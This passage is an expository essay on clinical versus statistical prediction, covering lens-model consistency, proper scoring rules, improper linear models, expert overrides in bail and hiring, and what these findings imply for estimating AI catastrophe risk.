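The name "consistency" is too broad for what *R*ₛ measures. A dean who always discounts high test scores when an applicant's grades are poor treats identical files identically, yet the dean's *R*ₛ is below 1 because a weighted sum can't reproduce the pattern. Karelaia and Hogarth use a more accurate label, "response linearity", in their diagram of the model.

Some inconsistency is certainly real. The Brunswik Society (2025), a group of researchers who carry on Brunswik's work, notes that people given identical cues often make different judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a review in which professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases correlated at 0.78 on average, a measure called retest reliability. If random variation were the only problem, *R*ₛ would be about 0.88, the square root of 0.78. The averages in the table are lower, so part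 of what counts as inconsistency in the equation is probably something else.

Some apparent inconsistency may be learning. The Manhattan tourist hears the true height after each guess and should start to rely more on the cues that prove useful. The tourist may also have to switch cues when another building hides the lower floors. The lens model equation fits a single set of weights to all the guesses, so it counts both kinds of adjustment as inconsistency. Scholten and colleagues criticize the equation for this, and Karelaia and Hogarth had already acknowledged the problem. Replacing a person with a fixed rule removes useful adjustments along with the noise.

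### Recht's argument from the scoring rule

In his 2025 paper, Recht explains Meehl's result without psychology. He starts from the premise that everyone in this literature judges a forecaster by an average over many cases.

Suppose each of *N* people has a set of cues *x* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives each person a prediction *p*, and a scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*) assigns a penalty. The forecaster's score is the average penalty over the *N* people.

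The forecaster knows nothing about a person except the cues, so two people with identical cues must get the same prediction. Recht can therefore sort the people into groups with identical cues. Let *n*ₓ be the number of people in the group with cues *x*, and let *q*ₓ be the fraction of them for whom the event happens. Everyone in the group has the same prediction *p*ₓ, so the average penalty can be added up group by group:

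average penalty = Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) × [*q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

Each bracket contains only one group's prediction, so the forecaster can minimize the brackets one at a time. The group's outcomes enter its bracket only through the rate *q*ₓ, so the best prediction depends only on that rate, whatever the scoring function.

Under the Brier score the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², and the bracket becomes

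*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on the prediction. It is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction for each group is its outcome rate. Recht notes that the same holds for every "proper" scoring rule, one that gives forecasters no reason to report anything but their real probabilities.

In a hypothetical group of 100 parolees, 60 men have steady work records and 6 of them violate parole, a rate of 10 percent. Of the 40 men without steady work records, 20 violate parole, a rate of 50 percent. Predicting 0.1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second gives an average Brier score of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25, which is 0.154. An expert who predicts 0.2 and 0.4 is off by 0.1 in each group and scores 0.164. If the expert's predictions also vary randomly by 0.1 above or below those figures, the score worsens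 to 0.174. This last increase equals the variance of the predictions around those figures, here 0.1², so it is the lens model's inconsistency expressed as a Brier penalty.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of how to score predictions already determines which predictions are best. He thinks that once both sides agree to compare averages, statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition almost by definition.

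### The best rule and the rule someone actually has

The theorem is correct, but it is about the best possible rule, which uses the outcome rates of the same people whose outcomes the forecaster is predicting. Nobody knows those rates until afterwards. Recht acknowledges this and suggests using the rates among earlier people as a reasonable guess. The accuracy of that guess depends on how many earlier people there were.

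Suppose someone estimates each group's rate from *m* earlier cases drawn at random from the same population. On average, estimation error adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*m* to the Brier score for that group. With 10 earlier cases per group, the estimated rule scores about 0.169 on average, which is worse than the steady expert's 0.164. With 100, it scores about 0.156 and beats the expert. The break-even point is around 15 cases per group. It is therefore consistent with the theorem for an expert who is only slightly wrong to beat a formula estimated from little data.

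Finding fifteen cases for each group gets harder as cues are added, because the number of groups grows quickly. Burgess's 21 factors allow more than two million combinations, and he had only 3,000 men, so almost nobody in such a table has an exact match. His point total avoided this problem by treating men with different favorable factors as alike if their totals were equal. Practical formulas nearly always need some such simplification. Finding out whether a simplification loses less accuracy than a particular expert's judgment takes data, not just the theorem. Recht warns that a rule can have too many cues, too few, or useless ones, and that missing data cause trouble in many predictions about people.

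The argument also depends heavily on the requirement that identical cues get identical predictions. Meehl's best-known example concerns a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Someone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the 90 percent figure. In the parole example, suppose an expert can pick out 10 men in the second group who are too ill to violate parole. Predicting zero for them and two-thirds for the other 30 lowers the overall score from 0.154, the best possible for a rule without that fact, to about 0.121.

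Recht answers that the formula should get the illness as a cue too, because Meehl's terms require both sides to have the same information. He adds that researchers can test a clinician's claim to recognize exceptions by counting how often those cases turn out as the clinician predicted. Both answers are reasonable where exceptions recur, but neither shows that formulas already contain the facts that experts notice. Judging by the experts' *C* of 0.17, formulas sometimes miss such facts.

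The argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the violation rate in the second group falls from 50 to 30 percent after someone draws up the table, the table's prediction is off by 0.2, which adds an extra 0.04 to its average squared error for that group. The expert who said 0.4 is off by only 0.1, which adds 0.01. According to Recht, such decay is common. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to prevent it, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within a few years.

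So "almost by definition" overstates the case. The theorem explains why experts find it hard to beat a well-made formula that has plenty of data and the same cues, since they can at best match the outcome rates. It also fits the many near-ties in the meta-analysis by Grove and his colleagues, because an expert whose estimates are close to those rates will score about as well as the formula. But only the actual comparisons showed that real formulas, built from limited and aging data, usually come close enough to the best rule to win or tie.

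### What the explanations require of a new problem

Forecasters can reduce inconsistency without outcome data. If a forecaster's answers vary at random around their average, the variance of those answers adds to the expected Brier score, whatever the outcome. This applies to forecasts about both parole and AI catastrophe. Fixing a procedure in advance should therefore help a little with any judgment that people would otherwise make differently from day to day.

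However, a fixed procedure can still give inconsistent results if its inputs are judgments. The invented estimate in the first section multiplied three judged inputs, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, to get 6 percent. If the same person had chosen 0.5 for the middle step on another day, the result would have been 7.5 percent. Sarbin's equation for predicting college grades avoided this problem because its inputs were a test score and a school record that anyone could look up.

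Consistency also does not improve calibration, which a single estimate such as 6 percent depends on. The lens model equation breaks down a correlation, and a correlation stays the same if a judge doubles every probability, so a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong by a factor of two every time.

Recht's argument requires much more. The question must have a few possible outcomes, a machine must be able to read the cues, scores must be averaged over many cases, and the future must resemble the past. "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" meets the first requirement because the answer is yes or no, but it is hard to group with other cases. In a group of one, the outcome rate is either 0 or 1. That rate is the best forecast in hindsight, but the derivation gives no way to find it beforehand.

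A forecaster could widen the group by counting earlier events as similar, such as past technologies that people feared. But the argument applies only after someone has sorted the cases, and it offers no method for sorting them. Recht adds that if the new cases turn out nothing like the old ones, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. Each step of a decomposed estimate also needs similar past cases. If a step has occurred many times, someone can count how often each outcome followed. In the invented estimate, all three numbers came from judgment, so the theorem gives no reason to expect any of them to be accurate.

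## Formulas built without outcome data

A formula does not always need outcome data to beat an expert. Researchers have built formulas from an expert's own past judgments and from equal or random weights, and most of these formulas have predicted at least as well as the experts. Within the literature that Meehl started, these results are the strongest support for the AI argument, because someone who multiplies judged probabilities to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event also has no outcomes to fit.

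### Models of the judge

A psychologist at a suicide prevention center talks to callers and judges how likely each one is to attempt suicide. The center rarely learns what callers did afterwards, and the information it does get is unreliable, so nobody can fit a formula to outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed improving such judgments by fitting a weighted sum, called a model of the judge, to the psychologist's own ratings of past callers and using it to rate new ones. The model's ratings don't vary with boredom, fatigue or distraction, as the psychologist's do.

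Goldberg could test the idea only on cases with known outcomes. He used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed, in the terms of the time, as either neurotic (disturbed but in touch with reality) or psychotic (out of touch with reality). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the sums with the diagnoses.

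The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 pairs. (*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the count as 26, but it is 25 in Goldberg's own figures.) The gains were small. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31, and no model improved on its psychologist by more than 0.07. In one of the seven settings the patients came from, the typical psychologist (0.20) did better than the typical model (0.13). The method doesn't need many judgments. Models built from a tenth of the ratings were still more accurate than their psychologists on the remaining patients in 72 percent of comparisons.

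Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a validity of 0.35, which was better than modeling a typical psychologist. A model of the averaged ratings had a validity of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so modeling the average removed little more, and it left out whatever the psychologists knew that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg thought averaging was probably the more powerful method, but it takes more work because every psychologist has to judge every case.

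Dawes knew of one published study in which models of judges did worse than the judges themselves. Forty-three loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, compared with 72 percent for their models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models beat their loan officers. Rescaling lopsided data is ordinary statistical practice, but Goldberg did it after the first analysis had gone against the models. Without data on which firms went bankrupt, nobody would have known that the ratios needed rescaling.

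### Random and equal weights

Dawes at first explained these results much as Goldberg had, by saying that the model distilled the expert's knowledge. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes how he came to doubt this. If the expert's weights hold valuable knowledge, a model of the expert should beat a formula with randomly drawn weights. Dawes asked a research assistant to run that comparison.

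An *improper linear model* is a weighted sum whose weights nobody fitted to outcomes. Random weights are the extreme case. Before using such a model, someone has to orient every cue so that a higher value points to a higher outcome, and put the cues on a common scale, usually by standardizing them. Standardizing a cue means subtracting its average from each value and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

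Dawes mentions two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the test score determines the ranking simply because its numbers are much larger. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the first applicant gets 1.33 for the test and −0.80 for grades, a total of 0.53. The second gets 0.40 and 0.80, a total of 1.20, and now ranks higher.

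For each set of cases, the assistant drew a random positive weight for every cue, computed the validity of the resulting sum, and repeated this 10,000 times. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes's 1979 paper lists them next to those of other methods:

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
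|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

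(The first three columns of figures are averages over judges, their models and the random formulas.)

Equal weights beat the judges in every row, and random weights at least matched them. Equal weights also beat the models of the judges. Both kinds of formula are perfectly consistent, so the differences between them (0.10 and 0.17 for the Illinois grades) must come from the judges' weights being worse than equal ones. The earlier evidence from the lens model suggested that much of the formulas' lead comes from better weights, and here people got better weights without consulting any outcomes.

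Several of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The two Illinois rows use the same 90 students and the same ten cues, so they aren't independent. The judges in those rows were graduate students predicting other graduate students' grades, and the judges in the last row were participants in a laboratory experiment. The Oregon admissions committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the 0.48 for equal weights. Only the first row has both professional judges and a large sample, and there the judges trail equal weights by 0.06 and random weights by 0.02.

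Fitted weights clearly do better in that row, with 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights, partly because outcome data can be used for more than fine-tuning weights. Goldberg had an actuarial formula for the same diagnosis that adds three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracts two others. Its validity was 0.44, nearly as high as that of the best possible weighted sum. Since each of its weights is plus or minus one, its lead over the equal-weight formula must come mostly from which scores it includes and which it subtracts.

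### Why the weights matter so little

Take two uncorrelated, standardized cues, *X* and *Y*. One person thinks *Y* deserves twice the weight of *X*, and another thinks the opposite. Their formulas are *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y*, and Dawes points out that these still correlate at 0.80. The covariance of the two sums is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each sum has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the correlation is 4/5. If the cues themselves have a correlation of ρ, the result becomes

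(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

which is 0.93 when ρ is 0.5. Students with high test scores tend to have good grades too, so two people who disagree about the weights will still rank most applicants similarly. Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" for this. Accuracy is highest at the best weights but falls off slowly around them.

The signs of the weights do matter. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and each has a validity of 0.3, *X* + *Y* has a validity of 0.42, while *X* − *Y* has a validity of zero.

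That example also shows how several weak cues can add up to a decent prediction. For *M* standardized cues with an average validity of *v* and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the validity of the equal-weight sum is

*v* / √[(1 + (*M* − 1)ρ) / *M*]

The sum of four cues with *v* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 has a validity of 0.47. The square root is less than 1 unless all the cues duplicate each other, so the sum predicts better than the average cue. Dawes uses the same reasoning to explain why equal weights must predict better than random weights do on average. Averaging thousands of random formulas gives the equal-weight formula, and an average of predictors that all have some validity is more accurate than the typical predictor in it.

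Weighted sums can work even when the true relationship is not a sum. For the experiment in the last row of the table, the experimenters assigned each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three still had a validity of 0.97. This worked because raising any one of the three raised the value, whatever the other two were. Dawes thinks this condition holds in most of the settings psychologists have studied, and that people are good at choosing and coding cues that satisfy it.

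Weights fitted to outcomes have their own disadvantage, because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they don't change from one sample to the next. Dawes says that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The table fits this fairly well, since equal weights predicted better in the Illinois data, which had nine students per cue, and fitted weights predicted better in the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per cue.

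According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, Wainer claimed that equal weights help in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they help only in very limited ones. Whether equal weights are better depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is. Investment is an extreme case. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites an estimate that an analyst choosing among 50 assets would need 500 years of data before "optimal" portfolio weights reliably beat equal shares.

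The same choice arises in combining people's forecasts, because a simple average is itself an improper linear model, as *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* notes. In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analyzed 530 experts' estimates of 580 quantities from their fields. Combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty with equal weights, which requires no outcome data, improved the predictions by 46 percent compared with combining only their middle estimates. Also weighting the experts by past performance, which does require outcome data, raised the improvement to 65 percent.

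### A larger test in hiring

A later study is valuable because Dawes's table has gaps, particularly a shortage of professional judges. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests and group exercises. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including leadership, communication and motivation, and then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall ratings and weighted sums of the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Some of the sums used random weights between 0 and 0.5, for which Yu and Kuncel ran 10,000 simulations per sample.

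| Sample | Experts | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight | Simulations in which random weights beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 77% |
| Food retailer, 1980–1988, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Food retailer, 1989–1999, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 100% |

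At the food retailer, every one of the 20,000 random formulas predicted performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings. At the financial firm, the formulas' advantage was slight. Yu and Kuncel don't know why the companies differed so much. They fitted the best weights to the same candidates whose performance they were predicting, so the figures in the column for those weights are too high to compare fairly with the others.

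Yu and Kuncel also tried drawing fresh random weights for every candidate, which makes the method inconsistent as well as arbitrary. This cut the average validity roughly in half in all three samples. They conclude that consistency matters more than the weights. That is true for the weights they tested, which were all positive, so no formula counted leadership against a candidate.

Some of the experts' apparent inconsistency may also have been disagreement with one another. Between 23 and 30 psychologists assessed each sample, and they may have had different ideas about what makes a good manager, whereas a formula applies one set of weights to every candidate. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to separate inconsistency from disagreement.

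Like Wittman's scale, the study is a helpful precedent for the AI argument. Here, a simple sum of ratings did better than the overall impressions of the people who gave them. But adding ratings of a manager's qualities is different from multiplying probabilities, and the result was again only a ranking.

### Problems with no measurable outcome

Dawes wanted to cover cases in which the outcome can't be measured at all, as well as those in which outcome data are scarce. A psychology department choosing graduate students would like to predict something such as "professional self-actualization". Nobody has defined it precisely, and even with a definition, researchers couldn't assess it until at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates. Dawes thinks the department can still be fairly sure that it goes along with intelligence, past accomplishment and a talent for impressing colleagues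 with smooth talk. Test scores, grades and letters of recommendation measure these, so the department could add up the three measures rather than rely on intuition.

The studies used short-term outcomes such as grades and diagnoses, and critics had asked whether the findings would hold for important long-range ones. Dawes concedes that they might not, but argues that the distant future is harder for both experts and formulas to predict. Experts would do better only if formulas lost accuracy faster as the horizon lengthened, and nobody had given him a reason to expect that. He adds that critics had failed to produce a counterexample in 25 years.

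The first part of this reply is sensible. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who trusts intuition more for distant events than for near ones. The second part has little force for the outcomes in question, because if nobody can measure self-actualization, nobody can produce a confirming example or a counterexample. The reply also supports only the claim that the formula predicts better than intuition. Both might still be nearly useless for events decades away.

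Dawes's main example of a decision without a measured outcome comes from Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they thought were more likely to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the new bullets caused much worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for its preferred bullet.

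The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should accomplish from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers answered the first with three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The resulting choice had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury than either the standard bullet or the hollow-point bullet the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

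In a footnote, Dawes says that only eight bullets were in contention. Every other bullet was worse than one of the eight on stopping power or harm and no better on the other criterion, so any weighting would have chosen one of the eight. Much of the success therefore came from rating the bullets on separate criteria, before anyone applied a weight.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, reanalyzed the ratings and found that the choice among the remaining bullets did depend on the weights. Hammond and Adelman's experts had rated 80 bullets, of which only three could come first under any weighted sum of stopping power and avoidance of injury. On scales from 0 to 1, the three scored as follows:

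| Bullet | Stopping power | Avoidance of injury | Value with equal weights | Value with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Compromise | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Most effective | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Equal weighting leads to the compromise bullet. For someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on stopping power, that bullet is worth only 65 percent as much as the most effective one. McClelland advises against equal weights here unless someone has checked that they suit the decision.

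McClelland argues that the case for equal weights depends on the cues not being strongly negatively correlated. The best available options usually involve trade-offs, because people discard any option that is worse on every count. He gives the correlation between the two desirable qualities of the bullets as −0.98. If *X* and *Y* are those qualities, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at −0.83, so two people who disagreed about the weights in this way would rank the options in nearly opposite orders. He suggests that people at least rank the criteria by importance and weight them accordingly.

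The weights in Denver reflected what people valued, while the weights in a forecast reflect how strongly each cue is related to what will happen. Agreement among the parties was a good result for a question of values, but it wouldn't show that a forecast was accurate. Dawes gives no data on what happened when Denver's officers fired the new bullets.

### What the formulas still relied on

Goldberg, Dawes, and Yu and Kuncel knew how their cases had turned out, so they could check formulas that they had not fitted to those outcomes. Goldberg argues that if models beat the judges they model wherever outcomes are available, it is reasonable to assume that they do so elsewhere. That assumption is fair for the suicide prevention center, which resembles the clinics he studied, but it gets weaker as the new problem differs more from the tested ones.

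Someone also had to know whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Random weights performed well only because Dawes had fixed their signs in advance. Harford says that this expertise is "smuggled into the choice of variables", and that a formula for marital happiness based on rainfall in Nigeria would be just as simple but useless. People often learn a cue's direction from past outcomes, even if nobody has recorded them systematically. Professors, for example, have seen many students with good grades do well. People have no comparable experience of advanced AI systems causing or avoiding a catastrophe, so they disagree about the direction of some cues. Publishing a system's design, for instance, might lower the risk by helping outsiders find flaws, or raise it by helping reckless developers copy the system.

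Standardizing also requires many cases. An applicant's test score of 750 became a standardized score of 1.33 only by comparison with other applicants' scores. An unprecedented event has no similar cases from which to calculate an average or standard deviation.

The world must also stay similar enough for the directions to hold. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simple formula sometimes survives change better than a complicated one. Suppose a flexible model learns at one hospital that a combination of symptoms raises a patient's risk by 10 points, but at another hospital the same combination raises it by only 4. At the second hospital, a simple model that ignores the combination is off by 4 points, and the flexible model is off by 6. In their mathematical setup, leaving a pattern out is better whenever less than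 half of it carries over. But a simple formula isn't protected in this way if the relationships it does use change. Lin and colleagues also say that the research on improper models does not show that linear formulas generally do better in new environments.

### Order and level

Nearly all the evidence for these formulas is correlations, which don't depend on whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. In the invented example below, three groups of 100 people face different risks of some event. Forecaster B gives everyone ten times the probability that forecaster A does.

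| | Events that occurred | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Middle group | 3 | 3% | 30% |
| High-risk group | 5 | 5% | 50% |
| Correlation with outcomes | | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Brier score | | 0.029 | 0.123 |

The correlation is the covariance of the predictions and outcomes divided by the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying every prediction by ten multiplies both the covariance and the standard deviation of the predictions by ten, so the correlation doesn't change. Forecaster B therefore has the same validity as forecaster A, even though B expected 90 events and only 9 occurred.

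In 1978 Remus and Jenicke raised a related objection. They argued that correlation was the wrong measure because it ignores how much harm different mistakes do, such as rejecting a qualified student or admitting a marginal one. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, a city wants the best airport site, and a police department wants the best bullet. They need a method that ranks the options well, and correlation reflects how well a method does that.

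This is a good answer for admissions. It could also apply to parts of AI policy, such as when a funder with a fixed budget wants to rank 50 research proposals. But it doesn't help a government that needs to know whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is closer to 6 percent or 0.6 percent.

A rule that wasn't fitted to outcome data can sometimes get a level right. A doctor once challenged Dawes to predict how well the doctor and his wife got along, and Dawes thought of subtracting a couple's rate of fighting from its rate of lovemaking. In data a colleague had access to, 28 of 30 happy couples scored zero or higher, and all 12 unhappy couples scored below zero. Zero was a natural dividing line that nobody had fitted, but only the couples' own reports of their happiness could show that it was the right one.

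Turning a score into a probability normally requires outcome data. Burgess could attach a violation rate to each point total because he had counted the violations. The applicant who scored 1.20 ranks above the one who scored 0.53, but neither number is the probability that the applicant will finish the degree. To estimate that probability, the department would have to look up what share of earlier students with similar scores had finished.

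## Structured procedures that leave the final judgment to a person

In the studies described so far, the final prediction usually came from either a person or a formula. Institutions often combine the two. A bail judge reads a risk score and then decides, and a psychologist fills in a checklist and then gives an opinion. Someone who multiplies judged probabilities and gets 6 percent can also override the result, reporting 10 percent because 6 feels too low. In most of the studies below, such combinations predict better than unaided experts but worse than the formula alone.

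### Broken legs and other exceptions

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from Meehl himself. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but if he has just broken his leg, that matters more than his record in predicting whether he will go this Friday. Grove and Meehl retell the story and argue that, although any particular fact like this may be rare, there are many kinds, and together they could affect a fair share of cases.

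Like Recht, Grove and Meehl answer that someone has to check how often the claimed exceptions turn out to be right. Where the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in most of those, they would beat the formula overall. They generally don't, so Grove and Meehl conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they overrule the formula. People miss this because they remember the times they corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the times they overruled a correct prediction.

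That conclusion is about disagreements as a group. Many of them may have nothing to do with a broken leg, because the expert has simply weighted the same facts differently or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl admit that good exceptions could be hidden among the rest, as in this invented example:

| | Cases | Expert right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 590 | 590 |
| They disagree because of a "broken leg" | 20 | 16 | 4 |
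| They disagree for other reasons | 180 | 74 | 106 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 700 |

The formula gets more cases right than the expert, but following it in all but the 20 broken-leg cases would do better still, with 712 correct. If the expert stopped making exceptions in those 20 cases but still overrode the formula in the other 180 disagreements, the expert's total would fall to 668.

A fact has to be very informative to justify reversing a confident prediction. If the formula gives a 90 percent chance that Glotz will go to the movies, the odds are nine to one that he will go. To make staying home more likely, the new fact must be more than nine times as common on the Fridays when he stays home as on the Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily passes that test, but a mild cold may not. If the formula had given 60 percent, a fact just over one and a half times as common would be enough.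 Forecasters who state probabilities can also respond to weaker evidence, for example by moving from 90 to 80 percent.

A broken leg is also unusual because everyone can see the cast and agrees on what it prevents. A parole board that overrules a score because a prisoner seems remorseful can't be nearly as sure that he is remorseful, or that remorse prevents crime. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether deliberate exceptions make predictions more accurate.

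### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later ran something close to that test on bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. They see two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation, along with facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

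A judge may overrule the algorithm just because they prefer to release more people or fewer, which isn't a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could still estimate misconduct rates because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers tracked how the misconduct rate among low-score defendants changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and extrapolated to a judge who released all of them. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs. The estimates depend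 on the extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than chance in choosing when to overrule it.

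The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they used information it lacked. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about setting bail, the better ones said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to overreact to vivid cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more defendants who looked low-risk.

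So broken legs do occur in this setting, and some judges recognize them. Those judges were much like the others in experience, politics and demographics, and the only notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Nobody could have picked them out by their experience, politics or demographics, and identifying them took outcomes from many cases.

Pressure to comply with the algorithm doesn't seem to help much either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

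### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms had introduced an online test, scored using the records of earlier workers, that rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

These firms worried most about turnover, since the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 percent, even though managers could ignore it. A formula can therefore improve decisions even when a person makes the final one.

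Managers who overrode the test more often gained less from it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average left 6 to 7 percent sooner. At locations where the exception rate was that far above average, the benefit of the test fell from about 25 percent to about 9 percent.

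Those managers may have faced weaker green applicants or known something about the yellow ones. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows 12 percent longer. Exceptions also brought no measurable gain in output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

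The study can't fully separate managers' choices from applicants', because the data don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that managers may have more useful private knowledge when the work is complex. The managers in this study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes.

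### Experiments with AI advice

Laboratory experiments let researchers measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in performance in units of standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*.

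People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is a little unfair to the combination, because it picks the better performer after the results are in, and some of that performer's lead may be luck. Adding a person made performance worse when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

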